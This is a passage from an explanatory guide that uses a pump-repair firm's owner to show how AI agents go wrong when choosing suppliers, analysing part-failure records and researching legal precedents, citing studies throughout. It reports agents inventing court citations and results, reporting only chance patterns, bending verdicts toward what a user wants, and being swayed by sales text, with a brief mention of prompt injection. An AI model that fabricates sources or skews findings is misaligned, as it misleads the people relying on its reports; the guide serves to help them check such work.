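Where a product appears on a page can affect whether an AI agent chooses it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a mock shop page with eight products in two rows. All three of the main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a supplier's chances of being chosen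 can change even when its offer doesn't.

The owner can test for herself whether the order of the quotes affects the agent's ranking. She gives the agent the same quotes in reverse order in a new session and checks whether the same supplier wins. If the winner changes, the ranking is too close or too unstable to rely on, though order may not be the cause, because agents' answers vary from one run to the next anyway.

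It is less clear whether current models still favour the first reply. Kireyev's agents saw all their options at once, so no hotel could answer sooner than another. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports anchoring in ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anchoring usually means that an early number pulls later judgements towards it. This is different from favouring the first reply, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models treat early and late information alike.

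Sellers also influence agents through their product descriptions. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this effect in price terms in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When GPT-4o chose between headphones, a claim that one pair was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price. A recommendation by audio experts offset 19.8%, and a warning that only a few were left in stock offset 1.6%.

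The effect depends on the model. Claude Sonnet preferred the expert-recommended headphones at equal prices but stopped choosing them once they cost 1.6% more. The experiment covered only headphones and coffee machines, and most of the models were old, so the percentages may not apply to industrial parts or newer models. If the 12.9% did apply, one sentence about satisfied customers could add $1,548 a year to the owner's $12,000 bill without the owner noticing.

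Buecheler and colleagues treated claims of popularity as true, and a popular product may well be a good one. But a real supplier can make the same claim even when it is false. Sellers can also use software to write their product descriptions. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, an AI agent rewrote descriptions using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of the cases, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's AI model.

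One precaution is to separate the facts from the sales text. The agent copies each quote's part number, price, freight, minimum order and delivery date into a table, and the ranking uses only the table. This doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent still has to read the supplier's text to fill in the table. However, the owner can check a few rows against the original quotes.

Even an agent unaffected by position or sales talk has preferences that its user never stated. On the same set of tasks in Kireyev's study, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Phi-4 Mini spent more partly because it gave more weight to quality. The customer hadn't said how much a better hotel was worth, so the choice of model decided that. The cheaper versions of GPT-5.4 also placed a higher value on review scores than GPT-5.4 did. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4 valued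 an extra point on the ten-point review scale at $107, the Mini version at $222 and Nano at $500. Eleven of the 23 models also preferred all five big hotel chains to comparable independents, although the number fell to seven once Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood.

If the owner insists on the same seal from the same manufacturer, she removes most of this discretion, and the offers then differ mainly in price, delivery and the seller's reliability. A spreadsheet is a better tool than a language model for finding the lowest price, because it can sort a column of prices without error. Allouah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

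### Why the lowest price can cost the most

Suppose a rival supplier offers the owner's seal at $10.00 each, the same price she pays now. The price falls to $9.50 for orders of at least 500 and to $9.20 for orders of at least 2,400. The owner has told her agent to get the lowest unit price, so it recommends ordering 2,400 at $9.20.

The unit price leaves out two costs. Every order takes staff time to place, receive and pay for, and every seal on the shelf ties up money and space. The full cost for a year is:

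yearly cost = D × P + (D ÷ Q) × S + (Q ÷ 2) × h × P

- **D** is yearly demand, 1,200 seals.
- **P** is the price of one seal, so D × P is the year's bill for the seals themselves.
- **Q** is the number of seals in each order. D ÷ Q is the number of orders a year, which can be a fraction, since an order may last longer than a year.
- **S** is the cost of handling one order, here $50.
- **h** is the yearly cost of holding stock as a share of its price, here 25%. It covers interest on the money tied up, storage, insurance and seals that age or go out of use.

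The formula uses Q ÷ 2 because stock falls steadily from a full order to nothing before the next delivery, so the average stock is half an order.

Small orders raise the handling cost and large ones raise the holding cost. At a fixed price, the total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best order size:

best Q = √(2 × D × S ÷ (h × P))

Purchasing textbooks call this the economic order quantity. At $10.00 it is the square root of 48,000, or about 219 seals. At $9.50 it is 225, but the supplier requires an order of at least 500 for that price. Total cost rises as orders grow past the economic order quantity, so the best order at $9.50 is exactly 500. At $9.20 the economic order quantity is 228, so the best order is again the minimum, 2,400.

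| Order size | Unit price | Seals | Handling | Holding | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | $10.00 | $12,000 | $274 | $274 | $12,548 |
| 500 | $9.50 | $11,400 | $120 | $594 | **$12,114** |
| 2,400 | $9.20 | $11,040 | $25 | $2,760 | $13,825 |

The agent's recommendation is the most expensive of the three options. It costs $1,711 a year more than ordering 500 at a time and $1,277 a year more than taking no discount. The owner would also have to pay $22,080 at once for two years' supply, compared with $4,750 for an order of 500.

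Yet the agent has followed its instruction exactly. The supplier is real, the price is correct, and no quantity-discount price on the list is lower than $9.20. Checking the deal against the instruction would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the instruction itself. The owner should have asked for the lowest total yearly cost for 1,200 seals, with the seals, handling, holding and freight shown separately.

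The 25% holding cost doesn't need to be exact, because orders of 500 remain the cheapest of the three plans at any holding cost between about 5% and 54% a year. At 25%, the unit price for the order of 2,400 would have to fall to about $8.06 to match them. Even if she used 2,400 seals a year, as the double-counting error in the first section implied, buying them all at once would cost $24,890, against $23,634 in orders of 500.

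The calculation assumes that she uses the seals at a steady rate and that the lower price applies to every seal in the order. Some suppliers discount only the seals above the threshold, so she needs to ask. The calculation also leaves out freight. Switching from $10.00 in small orders to $9.50 in orders of 500 saves $434 a year, with an average of 2.4 deliveries a year. If the rival charges more than about $181 in freight per delivery and her present supplier charges none, switching no longer saves money. The corrected total can also help her set a limit for talks with her present supplier.

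Current agents can do this arithmetic, but they sometimes leave out costs. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated shop for 30 days, buying from suppliers and selling abroad. They had to work out the landed cost, which is the supplier's price plus freight, tariffs, permits and selling costs. The product data came from the trading site Alibaba.com, and most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Accio, so they have a commercial interest in such agents.

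In one run, a pricing program written by MiniMax M2.5 sold 98 of 142 orders for less than their landed cost. Within a single run, a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, correctly calculated the cost of delivering one product to Brazil and made a 31.5% margin on the order, then underestimated delivery on another product and lost 37%. Overall, 51% of the runs lost money. That figure also reflects fines, advertising and poor guesses about demand, which the owner's agent doesn't have to deal with, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent would get her seal order wrong. Gemini's uneven results are more relevant, because an agent that calculates one quote correctly may still get the next one wrong.

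### What the owner can check and what takes a buyer

The owner can enter the formula in a spreadsheet and recalculate the three totals in a few minutes. She can read the minimum order and the freight terms in the written quote. If the quote doesn't mention freight, she should get the figure in writing before she compares anything.

She can also check that the supplier exists by looking it up in the official company register, confirming that the address and bank account belong to the same business, and calling a phone number she didn't get from the quote. For references, she should speak to customers the supplier didn't choose, perhaps through other repair firms or a trade association. Testimonials on the supplier's website are unverified claims of the kind that influenced GPT-4o. If the agent collects the references, she should call at least one of those customers herself.

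Some problems appear only after the goods arrive. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, for example, some suppliers overstate the quality of their products or understate the delivery time. A small trial order is the obvious protection. Fifty seals at $10.00 each cost $500, and the owner, who repairs pumps for a living, can judge the fit of a seal better than many professional buyers.

She can't judge from fifty seals whether the next five hundred will be equally good, or how they will wear over three years. An experienced buyer would ask how the manufacturer tests each batch and what happens when one fails. The buyer would also ask how much the supplier can produce or obtain, and whose orders it fills first when stock runs short. A customer who spends $11,400 a year may have to wait behind much larger ones.

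The hardest question is whether to depend on one supplier. Suppose the owner buys half her seals from the rival in orders of 500 and the rest from her present supplier at $10.00, in the best order size for that smaller quantity. By the same formula, this costs about $12,741 a year, or $627 more than buying everything from the rival. To decide whether a second supplier is worth the extra $627, she has to estimate how likely the rival is to fail her and how quickly she could find a replacement.

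## Reading failure trends

The owner of the pump-repair firm can check how often a supplier's parts have failed before she relies on that supplier. Suppose she also buys bearings from two suppliers, A and B, and asks her agent whose fail more. The agent reports 30 failures for A and 12 for B, and recommends dropping A. Both counts are correct, because the query used the right tables and counted nothing twice, but the recommendation is wrong.

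### Count, share and exposure

In this invented case, the firm has 3,000 bearings from A, in service for 24 months on average, and 600 from B, in service for six. A would have more failures even if both makes were equally good, because the firm has more of its bearings. B looks worse when failures are counted as a share of bearings in service, at 2% compared with 1% for A.

A's bearings have also had four times as long to fail. Exposure accounts for both differences, because it is the number of items in service multiplied by the time they have served:

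failure rate = failures ÷ exposure

A's exposure is 3,000 × 24 = 72,000 bearing-months, and B's is 600 × 6 = 3,600.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 12 |
| Share failed | 1% | 2% |
| Failures per 1,000 bearing-months | 0.42 | 3.3 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.28 to 0.59 | 1.7 to 5.8 |

B's bearings fail eight times as often as A's. If both rates held steady, 600 bearings from B would produce about 24 failures a year, and 600 from A would produce three.

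The 95% interval shows how far luck could have moved each rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, if the rate is steady and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Even the bottom of B's range is almost three times the top of A's, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. But if one careless fitter damaged five of B's bearings in a week, those failures share a cause and B's range should be wider.

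Early failures could also make B's rate too high. Many parts fail mostly in their first months, because of manufacturing faults or poor fitting, and less often after that. B's bearings are barely past that period, while A's record includes many later months. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every bearing from A has served at least six months and that all 30 failures happened in those first six months. A's early rate would be 30 ÷ 18,000, or 1.7 per 1,000 bearing-months, still only half of B's. With so few failures, though, a twofold gap could be chance. The owner should ask the agent to compare both suppliers over the first six months of service.

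She should also ask which date the agent counted exposure from. If it used purchase dates and 200 of B's bearings are still on the shelf, the true exposure is 2,400 bearing-months and the rate is 5.0.

### Bearings that have not failed yet

An agent estimating how long bearings last may average only the ages of the ones that failed. If B's 12 failures came after three months on average, it might report that B's bearings last three months, even though 588 of the 600 are still running. Statisticians call the lifetimes of those 588 right-censored, which SAS's *The RELIABILITY Procedure* defines as known only to be greater than the last running time. JMP's *Reliability Analysis* warns that leaving such items out biases the estimate. Omitting them also makes newer parts look worse, because few of B's bearings have been in service long enough to fail at 14 months.

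Censoring can also hide a costly defect. In *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, Meeker (2016) describes a refrigerator compressor that General Electric introduced in the 1980s. The company stopped its accelerated tests after a year without a failure, but that result revealed very little about the second year. By 1987, over a million compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and almost all of them would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million.

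In another of Meeker's cases, six of 1,703 bearing cages had failed, and the oldest had run for 2,220 hours. The specification allowed 10% to fail by 8,000 hours. To predict whether the cages would meet it, an analyst has to assume how quickly the failure rate rises with age, which is hard to estimate from six failures. Under three of the assumptions Meeker tried, 10% would fail by about 2,600, 4,000 or 6,500 hours. The cages miss the specification in all three cases, but the number of spares needed differs greatly. Meeker advises using engineering knowledge or past experience when there isn't enough data to choose between assumptions. An agent could easily report just one of these figures, and the owner would have no reason to suspect that there were others.

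GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* suggests using at least 35 failure times, and preferably 100, for a quick, simple analysis. The owner has 12 failure times for B.

### Changed records and mixed groups

Suppose that a year ago the firm introduced a new job sheet that requires a cause for every repair. Before that, a mechanic might have written "pump noisy, fixed", which the agent doesn't count as a bearing failure. Much of A's service time falls before the change and almost all of B's after it, so the records may undercount A's failures. The owner remembers when the form changed, but the database may not record it.

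Agents handle such changes inconsistently. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to reproduce a published analysis of survey data. The 1996 and 2006 surveys coded education differently, and one income column used 999,996 to mean "no answer". Without the original code, the agents interpreted these details differently from run to run, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

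The agent can instead read the old notes and label each one as a bearing failure or not, but the labels depend on the model and the wording of the request. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of model and prompt on questions where no true difference existed. For 94.4% of those questions, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. That figure measures how often someone could find a false difference by deliberately picking a combination, so it isn't the error rate of a single honest attempt. The owner can check the labels on twenty or thirty notes herself, since she knows what her mechanics mean by "noisy".

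The two groups of bearings may also do different work. Suppose the firm fits most of B's bearings in pumps that move gritty water:

| Pumps | A: failures / bearing-months | A: rate per 1,000 | B: failures / bearing-months | B: rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gritty water | 10 / 2,400 | 4.2 | 12 / 3,000 | 4.0 |
| Clean water | 20 / 69,600 | 0.3 | 0 / 600 | 0 |
| **All** | **30 / 72,000** | **0.42** | **12 / 3,600** | **3.3** |

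The totals are the same as before, but the eightfold gap has disappeared. In gritty water both makes fail at about the same rate, and B has had too little service in clean water for a comparison. The grit explains the failures, so switching suppliers would not help.

Meeker found a mixed group of this kind among 2,256 bleed systems, which draw air from jet engines. The failures followed one pattern at one base and a different pattern everywhere else. An agent can split the data by location only if the records include where each part is used. The owner may have to tell the agent which customers pump grit.

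### Searching forty parts for a trend

The owner might ask a broader question, such as which of her parts are failing more often than last year. The agent then tests each of 40 part types. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If none of the parts has a real trend and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87, or 87%

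On average, two parts would appear to be getting worse. If the agent reports only those two, the owner sees a specific finding with a credible-looking statistic and doesn't learn about the other 38 tests.

A vague request can lead an agent to report a pattern that may be due to chance. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship. Nine unrelated variables form 36 pairs, and 36 independent tests have an even chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

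A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 parts, each trend needs a p-value of 0.00125 or lower, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. The bearing gap would pass easily if the pumps all did the same work, because equal failure rates would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. But the stricter test misses more real trends. For a part that is easy to monitor, the owner can treat the agent's finding as a lead and check whether it holds in the next six months' records.

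False alarms also arise when someone analyses one question in many ways and keeps the result they like. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a language model makes this easy, because the user can run and revise the analysis immediately and repeatedly. Researchers guard against this by fixing the question and method before collecting the data. The owner can do much the same by writing down which parts she wants to compare, over what period and by what measure, before the agent starts.

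### How far agents disagree

Several experiments have given many agents the same data to see whether they reach the same conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. In each run, the agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose its own method. Agents often reached opposite conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but conclusions still differed among the remaining runs.

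Many of the differences come from data preparation, which summaries seldom mention. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task suited to a junior analyst, using twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Ten attempts with identical settings could produce different estimates, partly because of how the code handled missing values and partly because of how it sorted the data, which determined which of a person's records counted as the first appointment. Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, though a few would have supported the opposite conclusion. The models wrote their code without seeing any results, so an agent that can inspect and correct its work may be more consistent.

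In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of stock-market trades, and traced their disagreement to single choices. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume had grown, the middle half of their answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of that spread came from whether they measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Choosing between count, share and exposure could have a similar effect on the bearing question, and the owner can make that choice herself by asking for failures per 1,000 bearing-months.

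She can also run the question several times in separate sessions, as Cui and Alexander recommend, preferably with models from two companies. The runs must not have access to each other's work. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced disagreement among the agents. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because they imitated those reports, so agreement reached that way is weak evidence.

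A second agent may notice something the first one missed, but its objections need checking too. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), several AI analysts looked for choices that could affect published findings. Of the 55 affected findings, 41 came from only one analyst. Experts examined five cases from one of the agents. Two had seemed to change a paper's conclusions, but the experts thought the alternative analysis was probably less defensible than the original.

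### Asking for the answer one wants

The owner has a reason to want to find that B's bearings are bad, since proof would help her get a refund or a discount. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the risk that an analyst fails to find the truth from the risk that the analyst lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion.

Mild hints seem to do little harm. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the verdicts only modestly, but telling the agent to search for supporting results changed them a great deal. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The most insistent prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence by any means, which is much stronger than an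 owner's hopeful tone.

An AI agent can reach a different verdict from essentially the same estimates, as Alizadeh and colleagues found when they had Claude Code test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In 20 runs, it supported the hypothesis 10% of the time. When instructed to select supportive results, it supported the hypothesis 90% of the time, by leaving out the rule that turned estimates into a verdict. The owner can state such a rule in advance, for instance that B counts as worse than A only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and then check the verdict against the numbers.

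A demand for harsh criticism can distort the result in the other direction. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) collected 480 reports that a model wrote from summaries of statistical results. When the summary showed a genuine effect, the model never reached a wrong conclusion after a neutral request, but it doubted the effect in 97% of reports when asked to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses. When the sample was too small to settle the question, the model reached a wrong conclusion every time it was asked to look hard for positive signs. Most of those reports admitted that the sample was small but still treated the absence of an effect as established.

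Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, and another AI model judged the reports. The critical prompt also asked for a one-sided answer, so some of the 97% comes from the model following that instruction. Still, the neutral wording worked best and is easy to copy. The owner can ask what the records show and how sure the agent is, without mentioning the refund.

### Accuracy on analysis tasks

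Scores on the analysis tasks in *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark with open-ended business problems, averaged below 40%. Newer models would probably do better, though the low scores on Argo-Bench suggest that such work is still hard for them.

Much of the difficulty lies in planning the analysis. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and Lee, 2026) tested agents on company data that included text, images and documents, and gave them special tools for reading these. Misusing or avoiding the tools accounted for 36.3% of the points agents lost, while wrong tool outputs accounted for only 2.5%. An agent might likewise ignore the mechanics' notes and count only the entries in the failure code column.

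Good descriptions of the data also help. *AgentOnto* (2026) compared four existing methods on 606 requests, and they averaged between 43% and 55% correct. The paper's own system, which first prepares a structured description of what the data means, averaged 87.5%. The system's developers ran the comparison, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But *SynthCorp* (2026) also reports a substantial improvement from adding a single retrieved document.

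Most of an agent's errors in statistical code are silent, too. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) reports that agents remove almost all the failures in which a statistical script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value.

### What to ask, and when to call a specialist

The owner can put these questions to the agent in plain words. Some answers mean she should have an engineer or statistician look at the data before she drops a supplier or claims a refund.

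| Question | Answer that calls for a specialist |
|---|---|
| How many items are in service, and for how long since installation? | Installation dates are missing for many of them. |
| How many failures is this based on, and what is the 95% interval? | There are only a few failures, or the suppliers' intervals overlap. |
| How did you treat the items that are still running? | It left them out, or it predicts lifetimes longer than any item has served. |
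| Did the way we record failures change, and do the parts do the same work? | The gap shrinks or disappears when it compares like with like. |
| How many parts, periods and methods did you try? | It tried many and made no correction, or it can't say. |
| What do you get in a new session with another reasonable method? | The conclusion changes. |

By this standard, the bearing case should go to a specialist, because B has only 12 failures and the type of pump may explain them. A failure that could injure someone should go to an engineer regardless of the statistics.

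The repair records show when a bearing failed, but an engineer who examines it may find the cause, such as grit, poor lubrication or a bad fit, so the owner should keep the failed bearings and label each with its pump and failure date. She can also have the agent prepare a list for a statistician. It should include every bearing's supplier, pump type, installation date, and either its failure date or the date it was last known to be running. NIST, the American standards institute, covers methods for analyzing such a list in the reliability chapter of its online handbook.

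## Searching for legal precedents

Suppose the owner of the pump-repair firm has ordered 500 seals for delivery on 1 March, and by 15 March they haven't arrived. She wants to cancel and buy elsewhere, so she asks her agent whether the late delivery gives her the right to. If it does, she is also in a stronger position to press the supplier for a discount. If it doesn't and she cancels anyway, she may be the one who breaks the contract.

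She should first read the contract, because a term on late delivery might settle the matter, assuming a contract made by agents is binding. If it doesn't, the agent has to search statutes and precedents. A precedent is an earlier court decision that bears on the present question. Lawyers identify one by its name and its place in a published series. For example, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 348, starts on page 348 of volume 995 of a series of American federal decisions.

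The search has six steps, and the owner can do part of the work at each one:

| Step | What the owner can do | What takes a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a case | Give the agent the contract, the place and the facts | Judging whether the search missed better cases |
| Confirm that it exists | Look up the name and citation | Little, unless free databases lack the case |
| Confirm the quotation | Search the decision for the exact words | Little |
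| Read what it decided | See who won, and compare the facts with hers | Working out the rule the court applied |
| Check that it still stands and applies here | Note the court, the place and the date | Finding later decisions that changed the rule |
| Look for cases on the other side | Ask the agent for the supplier's best cases | Weighing the two sides |

### Checking that the case and the quotation are real

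All citations follow the same pattern, so a language model can easily write one for a case that doesn't exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions on such errors, records that the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

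The owner therefore has to look up the case without the agent. American decisions are on CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, and Canadian ones are on CanLII. Searching by name and searching by citation should lead to the same decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the location of a different case, *Malcolm*.

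A case that the owner can't find may still be real, because the free American databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup didn't find, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. She can ask a law library or a lawyer to search a commercial database, where a single query may cost up to $100.

She checks a quotation by opening the decision and searching for a few distinctive words from the quoted passage. Asking the agent to check its own quotations does not replace this step. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented,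 fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Tools made for lawyers try to prevent invented cases by first searching a database of real decisions. The language model then writes its answer from the retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In 2024, the publisher LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

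In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), mostly from Stanford University, tested such claims. They put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Lexis+ AI did best, giving accurate and properly supported answers to 65% of the questions.

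Many of the errors came from misreading real decisions. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held on a point about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, the tool said a court had recognised the property rights of players in an online game, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

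Errors like these are hard for a layperson to catch because the case passes every simple check. In an invented example, an agent cites *Marlow v. Teague* and quotes it as saying that a buyer who has waited two weeks may cancel. The owner finds the case and the exact sentence in it. But the sentence comes from the judge's summary of the buyer's argument, which the court rejects three pages later. Courts routinely describe both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts before giving their own conclusion, so an accurate quotation can state the losing position.

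She can catch some of these errors by reading the paragraphs around the quotation and then the end of the decision, to see who won. She can also list the facts that differ from her own case. For example, the contract in *Marlow* may have made the delivery date essential, while her order form says "about 1 March". She would need a lawyer to tell her whether that difference matters.

Specialists miss such errors too. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm apologised for citing an invented case, and its lead lawyer argued that this was only one of 58 citations. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where the firm's filing made claims about cases that those cases didn't support. Several partners had worked on the filing before it was submitted. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and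 the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to pay $10,000.

### Whether the case still applies, and what the other side could cite

A court can overturn an earlier decision, and a decision from one state or country may carry little weight in another. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a cited source must not only exist but also have authority over the question in the relevant place, on the relevant date and before the relevant court. A dissenting judge's opinion and a statute in force can contain the same sentence without supporting the same claim.

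The commercial tools in the Stanford study made errors about which rulings had been overturned. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the decision that overturned it as support. Westlaw's tool generated the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

To check whether a case still stands, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions and marks overturned cases. CourtListener doesn't provide this information, so the owner usually can't do the check herself. An answer can be wrong even when the citator shows that the cited case still stands. Lexis+ AI once gave an outdated answer about abortion law and linked it to a case that no court had overturned. The answer relied on that case's description of an older decision, which the Supreme Court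 had since overruled. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, so the reader had no case to look up.

A case can also be real, current and correctly described but irrelevant to the dispute. In *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state told Law360 about a filing that she believed a chatbot had written. It stated the law accurately, but none of it was relevant.

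The last step is to look for cases that help the supplier. As with the bearings, the owner should word her question neutrally and ask whether a two-week delay lets her cancel. In a new session, she can describe the same facts, ask for the supplier's strongest arguments, and check those citations in the same way. A recent decision from her own state in which a buyer in her position lost is useful to know about, even if she can't tell which line of cases would prevail.

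### Newer error rates

LexisNexis has replaced the version of its tool that the Stanford team tested, so the 2024 percentages describe products that have since changed. Later studies have mostly tested general-purpose models, on narrower tasks.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the citation. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025, so the rise may not have lasted.

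Errors add up over several citations, as false alarms did over the forty part types. If each of ten citations has an assumed 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad citation is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26, or 26%

At GPT-4o's 1.23% the chance would be 12%, and at GPT-5.1's 6.57% it would be 49%. These figures don't count real cases that the model misread. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that is weak on a topic may invent several cases. The chance of an answer with no invented cases is then higher than the formula gives, but an answer with one bad citation is more likely to contain others. If the owner finds one, she should distrust the whole list.

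Often no suitable precedent exists, or the search misses it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do then. Each question showed a passage from an American court decision that cites another case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model had to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of the listed holdings" the right answer. Six general-purpose models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had answered 88.2% correctly when the right holding was always on the list.

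Demir tested mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, and they couldn't look anything up, so a stronger agent with a database would probably do better. But if no court in the owner's state has ruled on a late delivery like hers, the agent may still offer the nearest case it can find instead of saying there is none. She can tell it that "no case found" is an acceptable answer, but the models in the test were given that option and often didn't use it.

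Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Accepting an answer from the best general-purpose model only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. The remaining questions went to a person for review, and in the owner's case that person would have to be a lawyer.

Software can also check citations, although it catches some kinds of error better than others. Liu and colleagues altered citations in excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI agents look for the changes. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, but the weaker models found only about half of the false quotations and misstated holdings. GPT-5 did best overall and found 84.4% of all the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, and in a document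 with fewer bad citations, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false alarms. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its warnings but found only 62.8% of the errors.

### What the court records show

Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases (59%) when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in October.

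The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, though the latest figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the level remains high. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

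A database like this records only errors that somebody caught. It can't show how often AI research goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings contain errors that the judge and the other side missed, or how many used AI without any error. It also leaves out mistakes that never reach court, as when the owner cancels her order because of a misread case and the supplier doesn't contest it.

The record probably also understates misread cases relative to invented ones, which are easier to catch. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Demir counted by court matter and found that 933 of 2,203, or 42%, included a real source that didn't support the claim. Judges may also leave out misread cases when setting penalties. In a 2026 judgment quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds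 AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a New York judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented cases alone. The fine did not cover the real cases she had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading.

#### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

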